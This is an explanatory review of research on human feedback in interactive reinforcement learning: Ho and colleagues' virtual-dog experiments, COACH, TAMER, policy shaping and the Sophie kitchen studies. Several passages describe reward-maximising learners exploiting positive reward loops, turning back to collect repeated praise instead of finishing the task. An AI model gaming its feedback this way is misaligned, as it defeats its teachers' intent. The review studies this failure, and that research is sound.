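These sums assume that one praise makes up for one scolding, which may not be true for a dog. So the researchers asked the teachers what a dog would prefer. Of the 39, 35 thought it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, but they were evenly split on a shock followed by a treat. In 2019 Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data, using each teacher's own answers to decide whether a loop that included punishment was positive overall. By this measure, too, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive loop.

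In the 2019 analysis, 15 of the teachers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 seemed to judge the tile instead of the move. They rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the garden.

This second pattern is misleading if it is a message about which move is right. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden. The other eight teachers fitted neither pattern. According to the 2015 paper, only one person gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximiser.

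The slider might have confused people because it combined a shock, which looks like reinforcement, with "Bad dog!", which looks like communication. To check, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new teachers. Half could give only physical feedback, on a scale that ran from a shock to a tap, a rub and then a treat, and half could give only words. Feedback from 36 of the 40 teachers with the physical scale contained positive loops, as did feedback from 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

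### Dogs that improve and dogs that turn back

A teacher who sees each dog only once has no chance to notice a loop and correct it. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people each trained one dog over eight "game days". The researchers scripted the dog's moves so that it seemed to learn. It wandered at random for two days, improved, and walked straight to the house on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop. The teachers gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. None of them had rated the dog as completely unresponsive to their feedback.

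The total fell when training lasted longer. In a 2019 version with 41 new teachers, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. It then received +0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The teachers still gave about +0.43 for each correct step along the path.

This result is the weakest evidence for the communication hypothesis, because a teacher who used rewards as incentives would also reduce them until the loop no longer gave the dog a net positive reward. Ho and colleagues reply that such a teacher could easily have made the loop's total reward negative, and that the dog may have had other loops with a net positive reward that they did not test.

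The largest experiments used dogs that learned from the feedback. In three studies with 180 people each, every teacher trained one of six learning programs for ten game days of up to ten moves each. Four programs were reward-maximisers, which differed in whether they planned ahead with a map of the yard or learned by trial and error, and in their initial reward estimates for untried moves. The other two were action-signalling learners.

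In the first study, the dog made a random move about one time in five, and in the second it always made the move its program ranked highest. The third study replaced the dog with a muddy four-year-old child, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to enter the house or the bathroom. The reward-maximisers tended to turn back before the end and walk up the path again for more praise, which their teachers kept giving them.

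The teachers did not reduce their rewards for correct steps any faster when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first study, the programs that planned ahead received slightly larger rewards than those that learned by trial and error, although the planning programs were better at exploiting rewards and less likely to learn the task. Knox and Stone found something similar in their maze with a pit, where the weaker planner did less harm.

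Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check whether anyone could have taught the maximisers in so short a time. One type of teacher punished the dog moderately for entering the garden or walking backwards, and gave it a large reward only for reaching the house along the path. This worked with all six programs, including the action-signalling ones, so incentives were the safe choice for a teacher who did not know what kind of learner she had. Most people did not find this strategy, although the instructions promised a bonus if the dog later did well on its own.

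A program that reads feedback as communication can still misread it. One of the two action-signalling learners initially assumed that the teacher liked or disliked particular tiles. When a teacher praised it for walking along the path, it at first treated being on the path as the goal and had to learn that only the house mattered. The other considered every possible policy equally likely, and people generally had more success with it.

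### From what people do to what they mean

The argument for the communication hypothesis has four steps:

1. If a loop pays more than finishing the task, a learner that maximises its total reward will follow the loop.
2. People create such loops, and keep them going even when the learner exploits them.
3. So the feedback that people give does not suit a reward-maximising learner.
4. So people mean their feedback as communication and not as reinforcement.

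Ho and colleagues prove the first step for a teacher whose feedback stays fixed. It is nearly true by definition, though it requires a learner that looks far enough ahead and optimizes only for the feedback. The experiments support the second step, at least for this yard and these teachers, and the third follows. The fourth is an inference from what people achieve to what they intend, and the two often differ.

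Another possible explanation is that people intend their feedback as reinforcement but plan it badly. To avoid every loop, a teacher must add up the rewards along routes the dog has not yet taken. In 2017, Ho and colleagues themselves described this kind of teaching as "difficult and computationally expensive". In their 2019 paper, they also note that positive loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Nobody takes a loop in a programmer's reward formula as an attempt to communicate with the program, so a loop in a teacher's feedback is not enough to show that the teacher meant to communicate.

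The best argument that the teachers did not mean their praise as an incentive is that they kept giving it when it failed. They could see without any calculation that the dog kept turning back at the door, and they could simply have praised it less for walking up the path. They also knew how well the dog was doing. In the eight-day experiment, their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Someone who meant the praise as an incentive, and watched it fail day after day, would presumably have tried something else.

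This makes bad planning less likely, but I would not say it rules it out.

The comparison between learners covered only the rewards for correct steps. A teacher can also make a loop unrewarding by punishing the steps back more harshly, and in Knox and Stone's maze the teachers of far-sighted robots tended to punish more. Teachers may also need more than ten short game days with a cartoon dog to work out why it keeps turning round.

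One kind of reinforcement is also hard to distinguish from communication in these experiments. Many people probably believe that a treat simply strengthens whatever the dog has just done. A teacher who believes this rewards each correct step without thinking about the total reward. She means her feedback as reinforcement, but it is the same feedback that someone who is communicating would give.

On this reading, the teacher assumes a myopic learner, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2015 that their two models coincide for such a learner. As evidence that teachers don't assume this, they report that most teachers thought a dog would accept two scoldings for the sake of four later praises. But those teachers were judging a complete sequence that the researchers had shown them, and they might still not expect a dog to plan such a sequence itself.

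### Punishments that cost nothing

Separating the message from the incentive is a more direct way to study intention. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) did this in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, with four experiments on how people think about punishment. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless kind. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected a recipient to learn more when the message was easier to infer. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier summary of the work, calls the harmless punishments "costless".

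Bad planning does not explain this result well, because people can see that a punishment takes nothing from the recipient without adding up rewards along a route. If they thought of punishment purely as an incentive, they should expect such a punishment to fail. However, disapproval can be unpleasant in itself, so the punishment may still work partly as an incentive. The experiments also concern what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from its actual effects and from how people would treat a robot.

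Other research also suggests that people treat punishment as communication. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes an experiment by Molnar and colleagues (2020), in which people were willing to choose a milder punishment for an unfair partner if the partner would read the reason for it. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments aimed at a person with punishments aimed at an act. When the recipient had mistaken one kind for the other, people predicted the recipient's future behaviour from the mistaken belief, not the actual punishment.

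The meaning of a punishment also depends on who imposes it. In *What people learn from punishment*, observers generally judged an act to be more wrong if an authority had punished it, and more wrong still if the punishment was harsh. These effects largely disappeared when observers did not believe that the authority cared about justice. A fine costs the same whoever imposes it, so the incentive cannot explain the difference.

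But people also punish for reasons other than sending a message. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. When players could tell their partners how they felt after each round, they punished betrayal less often, but expressing emotion did "not come close to replacing" punishment.

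### The case for reinforcement

The strongest evidence for reinforcement comes from animals. Experimenters have used rewards and punishments to change the behaviour of sea slugs, rats, cats, pigeons and chimpanzees, and a sea slug is very unlikely to infer what the experimenter intends. To teach a pigeon to peck a button, a trainer gives it food for moving towards the button, then for touching it, and then for pecking it. If the trainer stops rewarding each stage once the bird has mastered it, the bird cannot get extra food by repeating the earlier stages.

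So people can design feedback for a reward-maximiser if they know how. Most of the workers who trained virtual dogs were not chosen for this skill. Ho and colleagues asked the teachers in the eight-day experiment whether they had experience of training dogs, but do not report whether those with experience created fewer loops. A study of professional trainers would help show whether the loops come from a basic way of thinking about reward or from lack of practice.

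Reinforcement is difficult to use in practice. A pigeon given food may not know which of its recent movements earned it, and Skinner found that pigeons repeat movements that merely happened to come before the food. The trainer also has to watch for any other action that rewards for intermediate steps might encourage. In their 2017 paper, Ho and colleagues argue that these difficulties help explain why animals seldom seem to teach each other by reward and punishment, although they learn well from both.

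One of the few attempts to measure teaching by reward among animals followed macaque mothers who "puckered" at their infants to encourage them to walk. The encouraged infants walked significantly more than the others in only one of twelve weeks. The closest thing to a clear case is the female cowbird, whose wing stroke leads a male to sing the preceding song more often, but this happens only in courtship. Ho and colleagues suggest that reward becomes an efficient way to teach only when the learner can infer what the teacher means, though they accept that teaching among animals may simply be hard to detect.

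Pet dogs and children are hard to explain under either hypothesis. They are good at getting rewards, yet ordinary owners and parents manage to teach them. If these teachers create as many loops as the online teachers did, a learner that only maximises reward should often learn the wrong thing. Ho and colleagues conclude that dogs and children probably read feedback as communication, and they cite research in which dogs, unlike wolves, responded to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact.

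But a real dog may also think only about the next treat, get tired of walking up and down, or want to go indoors, and any of these would make a loop not worth repeating. Nobody has yet shown how often children or dogs exploit loops in everyday life.

Ho and colleagues (2019) accept that people may mix the two strategies and that communication depends partly on reinforcement. A treat can mean "right" and a shock can mean "wrong" because dogs like treats and dislike shocks. If the signs were arbitrary, an owner could just as easily use a shock to mean "right".

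## Feedback judged against how the learner is doing

Feedback is *policy-dependent* when the rating of an action changes with how well the learner is currently behaving. For example, a trainer might give a dog a treat for doing better than usual, rather than for doing the right thing. As the dog improves, an action that was once better than usual may become worse than usual and no longer earn a treat. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presented evidence that people give such feedback and introduced COACH, an algorithm designed to learn from it.

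Suppose a robot in some situation has three possible actions, with returns of 2, 6 and 10. A teacher who compares each action's return with the robot's current average is rating the action's advantage. While the robot nearly always takes the worst action, its average is about 2, so she rates the middle action about +4 (6 − 2). Once the robot averages 8, she rates the same action −2 (6 − 8).

| Robot's current average | Action worth 2 | Action worth 6 | Action worth 10 |
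|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| 8 | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

In every row, the actions are in the right order with the same gaps between them, and only the zero point moves. This pattern distinguishes policy-dependent feedback from other causes of changing ratings. Noise, such as a slip of the finger, is unrelated to the robot's progress. A tired teacher presses the keys less often, but tiredness gives her no reason to punish what she used to praise. A teacher who changes her goal changes the order of the actions, not just the zero point.

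Many algorithms assume a fixed human reward function, in which each action in each state has one true rating and every key press is a noisy measurement of it. Policy-dependent feedback violates this assumption. If the algorithm has stored an early +4 for the middle action and a later +2 for the best one, it will choose the middle one. Averaging the middle action's +4 and −2 gives +1, which was not the right rating at either time. Relying only on the latest ratings also fails, because an action that the robot always takes gets 0 whether it is the worst or the best.

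### The dog that was bad, alright or good

To test whether people rate this way, MacGlashan and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told the teachers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

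Each teacher watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to +50, with "do nothing" at 0. The researchers had scripted the walks, so the ratings did not affect the dog. On the first two walks, one group saw a bad dog, one an alright dog and one a good dog. On the third walk, all three groups saw the dog take the same alright route, and the researchers compared their ratings of its first step.

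| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most teachers whose dog had behaved badly rewarded the step, while most teachers in the other two groups punished it. Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other. Neither fatigue nor a change of goal easily explains the difference, because all the teachers had already rated two walks and had the same instructions.

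The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that teachers praised the improved dog. The evidence for praise rests only on a one-sided test (p < 0.05), and the mean was low despite a median of +24, which shows that some teachers punished the step. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but the means, spreads and test statistics suggest very roughly 15 to 25 per group.

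### How COACH learns from advantage

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The algorithm uses this estimate to make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. On average, an accurate critic's estimate equals the advantage. If people already rate actions by their advantage, the learner doesn't need a separate critic, so COACH uses the person's feedback instead.

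The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ (theta). When action a in state s receives feedback f, COACH changes them as follows:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner chooses the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. Dividing by the probability stops actions from gaining an advantage simply because the learner chooses them more often.

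For example, suppose a robot goes left or right with equal probability, and α is 0.05, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations. With the formula they used to turn θ into probabilities, feedback of +4 for going right raises the probability of that move from 50% to 55%. Feedback of −2 lowers it to 47.5%, and feedback of 0 leaves it unchanged. A teacher can therefore stop giving feedback once the robot has mastered something, and the robot will not unlearn it.

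The convergence argument rests on a theorem that Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. If the feedback equals, on average, the return that follows the action, these small changes to the policy move it towards a higher expected return. The teacher can also subtract any amount from the feedback without altering the average direction of the changes, as long as she subtracts the same amount for every action in a given state.

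To see why, suppose the robot goes right 80% of the time, and a generous teacher adds 1 to every rating. The extra point pushes the policy towards right by 0.2 units each time the robot goes right, and towards left by 0.8 units each time it goes left. The robot goes right four times as often, so the pushes cancel: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8.

The learner's current average is such an amount, so the teacher can move the zero point as the robot improves and the robot will still learn in the right direction. COACH should then reach a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different policy might be better.

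A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds acts too fast for anyone to rate each one. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, and each key press adjusts the policy for everything in the record. At each step, the software multiplies the old record by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 and adds the newest action. With λ = 0.95, an action from one second earlier keeps 21% of its weight. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier keeps 83%.

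### What the proof assumes

A teacher would need to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, to give exact advantages. In practice, she estimates the learner's policy from its behavior. In Ho and colleagues' study, set in a small garden, people judged a dog's ability very accurately, but a robot with a camera may behave differently for reasons its teacher cannot see. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy.

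Eligibility traces make accurate ratings more important. With a long trace, praise for one step also strengthens the steps that led to it, so the learner is again trying to maximize its total rating. This does no harm if the ratings are true advantages. A robot that always walks in a loop is doing no better than usual, so its ratings average zero and it gains nothing from the loop. But if the teacher keeps giving +1 for every correct step, the ratings around the loop again add up to more than zero.

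Ho and colleagues found in their longer experiment that some teachers keep praising the dog even after it has mastered the task, when the advantage of a correct step is zero. A COACH learner with a short trace could tolerate this praise, but one with a long trace might start walking in circles.

The original COACH also ignores the discount factor, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. It gives an update at the tenth step the same weight as one at the start, although the theorem requires later steps to count for less. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10, so left is better only when the discount factor is above 0.6. If the teacher simply gives these rewards as feedback, COACH acts as though the factor were 1 and always goes left.

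They found that COACH can also settle on a poor policy when feedback only marks each action right or wrong. In the body of the paper, they accept the original argument about advantage feedback, but their abstract lists this kind of feedback among the cases where COACH can behave sub-optimally. Their revised algorithm, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of feedback if the teacher is consistent.

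The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes the learner earns 1 for every correct action forever, so it does not cover a task like Kermitbot's episodic maze, where the rewards stop at the goal.

### Teaching habits that suit COACH

Professional animal trainers deliberately change their feedback as the animal improves. MacGlashan and colleagues take three ways of doing this from a textbook on behaviour modification and show that advantage feedback produces all three.

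With *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises an action less as the animal adopts it. In the table of three actions, the middle one's rating falls from +4 to 0 as the robot comes to choose it every time. This saves the teacher work, and she doesn't have to announce that training is over. *Differential feedback* means giving more reward for a larger improvement, such as +8 for the best action when the middle one gets +4. This shows the learner which changes matter most.

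*Policy shaping* means rewarding a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishing it later. Examples include the change in the middle action's feedback from +4 to −2 and the praise for the formerly bad dog's detour. A teacher can use policy shaping to lead a learner through easier skills to a difficult one, even one the learner would never find by chance.

COACH is less suited to a teacher whose only feedback is one large reward at the end of the task. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with programmed teachers in an 8-by-5 grid, where the learner had to reach the far corner without crossing six forbidden cells. When feedback came only from the task's own rewards, COACH did badly without an eligibility trace. With a trace (λ = 0.9), it learned to behave reasonably, but more slowly than Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward.

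When the programmed teacher rewarded each correct action by a fixed amount, Q-learning got caught in loops. TAMER, which predicts the teacher's rating of each action and picks the action with the highest predicted rating, did slightly better than COACH. With advantage feedback, COACH did best. TAMER started very badly. Its median run nearly caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs never improved in 100 episodes. Q-learning still failed in 14% of runs after 100 episodes.

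The simulation confirms that each algorithm works well with the feedback it was designed for. But the programmed teacher calculated advantages from the learner's exact policy, which no human teacher can do. It is also unclear how much advantage feedback harms TAMER. TAMER keeps revising its predictions, so it may keep up with a standard that changes slowly, and Shah and colleagues note that it has done well with advantage feedback in other experiments.

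### One teacher with a robot, two in Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues also used a Nintendo Wii controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The teacher could give −1, +1 or +4, and the +4 button used the very long trace. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes: following a ball, keeping a set distance from it, hiding from it, moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and going to the cylinder.

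For the last of these, the teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave +4 when it arrived. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget old lessons as it learned new ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this forgetting on purpose. They taught a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward key many times in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it moved forward. Suppose it had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and once that fell below 3, the robot would move instead. In COACH,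 by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

The demonstration shows clearly how praise can weaken the behaviour it follows. The wider comparison is less informative because one of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, which suit COACH. The success with the lure also depended on the long trace, which TAMER lacked, so it does not show that treating feedback as advantage caused the success.

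*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which extended the algorithm to a neural network that learned from screen images in Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, it first learned to compress images without a teacher and reused stored feedback. The stored feedback consisted of short stretches of play, each ending with the teacher pressing a key. An added term in the update kept the action probabilities close together, so a few key presses could visibly change the behaviour.

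Two of the researchers did the teaching. With fewer than 100 key presses and 10 to 15 minutes of training, Deep COACH learned either to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. The results cover five runs of the first task and three of the second. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it patrolled with frequent stops and in some runs permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH did not learn either task reliably.

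Deep COACH departs from the theory in three ways that matter for policy-dependent feedback. First, it always takes the most probable action, because random moves would confuse the teacher, but a shift in the feedback's zero point cancels out only if the learner samples its actions at random. Second, the teacher can give only +1 or −1, so a single press cannot show how large an improvement is. Third, stored feedback reflects the teacher's standard when she gave it, so an old +1 may keep strengthening an action that she would now punish.

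Arumugam and colleagues corrected for changes in the probability of each stored action, but not for changes in the teacher's standard. They observed brief lapses late in training and attributed them to updates from stored experience. Stored praise that no longer matched the teacher's standard could have contributed, though they did not test this.

### What standard do teachers use?

The dog experiment shows that earlier behaviour affects ratings, but the ratings do not match advantage well. A dog that takes the alright route every time is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet its teachers gave the step an average rating of −18.3. If ratings matched advantage, teachers would also punish a dog that fell from good to alright more than one that was alright all along. They punished it slightly less, though the difference was not reliable.

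Another possible standard is the best route. Researchers call the shortfall from it *regret*. In the example with three actions, the middle action always has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4, however well the robot is doing. Regret explains why teachers punished both the alright dog and the formerly good one, but not why most of them rewarded the formerly bad one. Perhaps people hold a learner to the best route but make an exception when it has just improved. They may also expect a dog to get better with training, so that taking the same detour a third time disappoints them.

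The experiment also cannot show whether teachers compare a route with the dog's average or with its latest attempt, because each dog behaved the same way on both earlier walks. Researchers could test this with a dog that alternated between good and bad routes. Teachers who track its average should rate the alright route the same whichever walk came last, while teachers who look for improvement on the previous walk should rate it higher after a bad one.

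More recently, *Pref-GUIDE* reanalysed live ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games for 5 or 10 minutes each. People often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen, who wrote the study, suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. But noise could also explain such differences, and the study does not test whether people rated the same behaviour lower as the agent improved.

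Their remedy provides some indirect evidence. They compared ratings only within windows of about five seconds, over which a teacher's standard should hardly move, and learned which behaviour the person preferred. This is like comparing actions within one row of the table. Agents did worse without the windows. If the inconsistency were only random noise, unrelated from one moment to the next, comparing nearby ratings should have helped less. The result therefore suggests that ratings drift, but the cause could be tiredness or a changing goal rather than the agent's progress.

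The designer may also be able to influence which standard people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to choose between short clips of a vehicle that earns points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. People who were shown each clip's calculated regret or total reward, or were trained in one of these standards, made choices that closely followed that standard. Rewording the question had a reliable effect only for some standards and settings. Training in one of the standards did not carry over to a new task, possibly because that standard was too tiring to use.

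Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test the learner's own average as a standard, and their participants compared finished clips rather than teaching an improving learner. Still, if a short lesson can change what people compare a clip with, the instructions in the dog experiment may also have changed what teachers compared the dog's steps with, because they described the dog as bad, alright or good before the teachers rated any steps.

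## What silence, encouragement and hints mean

TAMER and COACH both treat a key press as a judgment of the learner's past behaviour, and a missing key press as carrying no information. Teachers often break these assumptions. They reward a learner to encourage it or to point it towards the next step, and some stay silent on purpose because they expect the learner to take silence as approval or disapproval.

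### Baking a cake with Sophie

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie stands in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn, pick things up, put them down, or use one object on another. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a programmed reward of −1.

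The teachers gave rewards from −1 to +1 by dragging the mouse up or down. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was "about" that object. The software recorded this but did not use it, because the researchers only wanted to see how people would use the option. The researchers told the teachers they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do, and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one of the teachers succeeded.

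Many teachers tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. If they had only been rating past actions, their object rewards should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight teachers, fewer than half did. The clearest case is a reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Of the 18 teachers, 15 gave rewards of this kind. Sophie's software credited them to the robot's last action, which might have been turning round.

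Being able to click on an object may have led people to point, so teachers with two plain keys might give fewer hints. But in interviews, many said they had used, or tried to use, the object rewards to show Sophie what to use next.

The teachers also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so Sophie's progress does not explain this. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some of the teachers said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may give up on criticism because the robot shows no reaction to it, even though a negative reward does change the estimates in Sophie's algorithm.

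The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 for the whole session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to lose interest and give less feedback over time. In interviews, teachers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot did not react at once. Several described Sophie as learning in stages, which is a fair description because the algorithm explores more or less at random during an attempt and shows what it has learned only after a restart. Many teachers also stopped using object rewards after correctly concluding that clicking on an object made no difference.

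So people who knew nothing about the algorithm worked out a good deal about it by watching. But their response did not suit it very well, because this kind of learner benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. The study was small, and some of the analysis covers only 13 people, partly because a software error cut four sessions short.

### Separate buttons

If people use one channel for several purposes, the designer can give them more channels. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the game to accept hints. Dragging the mouse still gave a reward, but right-clicking an object now directed Sophie's attention to it. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, reports that non-expert players who could give hints trained Sophie in fewer attempts and with fewer actions, and that Sophie failed less often and spent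 less time in irrelevant states.

This improvement has two possible causes. The hints gave Sophie new information, and they may also have led people to send fewer messages other than ratings through the reward channel. Comparing games with and without hints cannot separate these effects.

In a later experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal gave teachers a separate button for encouragement. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues report in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that people who had this button used the rating channel less for encouragement, and that the learner did better because the ratings were closer to what its algorithm was designed for. This supports the first explanation for at least part of the surplus of praise.

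Another approach keeps a single feedback channel and changes how the software interprets it. People scold a child or a dog for what it is about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER, built for a humanoid robot called Nexi, that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. Its great advantage is that the robot can learn to avoid a disaster without first causing one. But the teacher must be able to tell what the robot is about to do.

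### What to do after a "no"

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, argue that praise means the learner's action was good, while criticism means both that the action was bad and that the learner is now in a bad situation and should do something about it. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses only the first part of the criticism. It lowers its estimate of the action's value and then chooses its next move as usual.

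To use the second part, Thomaz gave Sophie an "undo" response. After a reward below −0.25, the robot reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. It could not undo using one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl. In an online experiment, 97 people trained Sophie either with or without this response.

| Average per training session | Without undo | With undo |
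|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last could be due to chance. After the first study, Thomaz and colleagues had suggested that teachers might also criticise more readily if their criticism had a visible effect. The undo experiment did not test this, because it measured how well Sophie learned rather than the balance of praise and criticism.

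Thomaz programmed a physical robot, Leonardo, to stay where it was after a "no" instead of undoing its last step. It then waited for the teacher to talk it through the rest of the task. This suits a teacher who means "not quite, there is more to do", because undoing the step would lose some of the robot's progress.

### Labels that may be wrong

*Policy shaping* treats each key press as a label of "right" or "wrong" on an action, given by a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. Griffith and colleagues introduced the method in 2013 and tested it with a simulated teacher. Its main parameter is the teacher's consistency, C, the probability that any one label is correct. C is 1 for a flawless teacher and 0.5 for one who presses keys at random.

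Before any feedback, the learner gives each action an even chance of being right. If an action then receives n more positive labels than negative ones,

P(action is right) = Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

With a consistency of 0.8 and two more positive labels than negative, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each positive label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each negative label divides them by 4, so ten positive and eight negative labels give the same 0.94 as two positive labels alone.

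In much the same way, the action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues tested with virtual dogs treats a full reward as a label from a teacher who is correct about 88% of the time.

The learner can combine these probabilities with what it learns from a programmed reward. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose its own experience gives a 30% chance of choosing left and a 70% chance of choosing right, and the teacher's labels make left 94% likely to be correct. If she has given no labels for going right, that action stays 50% likely to be correct, and the chance of going left rises from 30% to about 45%. If she has twice labelled going right as wrong, the chance of going left rises to 87%.

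The formula treats each label as independent evidence, but a teacher who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it the same way again. After five identical mistakes, the learner would assign the wrong answer a probability above 99.9%. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only an approximation, and used a cautious consistency of 0.7 in their experiment.

In that experiment, 26 people watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a learner that played 1,000 games, and measured how useful the labels were by the learner's average score over those games. For comparison, they used labels from a program with one winning strategy.

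| Source of the labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one way to win | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

People's labels were more useful than the program's. The program marked any action that differed from its own plan as wrong, even if the action was part of another way to win, while people could approve of several good strategies.

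When Cederborg and colleagues told people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the labels became less useful. This may be because they also asked this group to press the "correct" key only when sure that the action was the best one. Telling people that Pac-Man would take silence as disapproval made little difference. Since everyone was rating recordings, the experiment does not show how people would use silence with a learner that responded to it.

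### When silence is an answer

The Pac-Man teachers were silent 30% of the time on average. In the policy shaping formula, silence leaves n unchanged, so the learner gets nothing from it. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) argues that silence can be as informative as a key press if the learner knows the teacher's habits.

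Teaching strategies can be divided into four types. A *balanced* teacher usually rewards right actions and punishes wrong ones. A *reward-focused* teacher rewards right actions and usually ignores wrong ones, while a *punishment-focused* teacher punishes wrong actions and usually ignores right ones. An *inactive* teacher seldom responds to either.

Their algorithm SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, models the teacher's response in two steps. First she judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε (epsilon). Then she decides whether to press a key. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was right, and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

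after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a teacher misjudges 10% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, and stays silent after 80% of the actions she judges right and 10% of those she judges wrong. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 after a right action and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 after a wrong one. Her silence is about 4.3 times as likely after a right action, so the learner should count it as approval.

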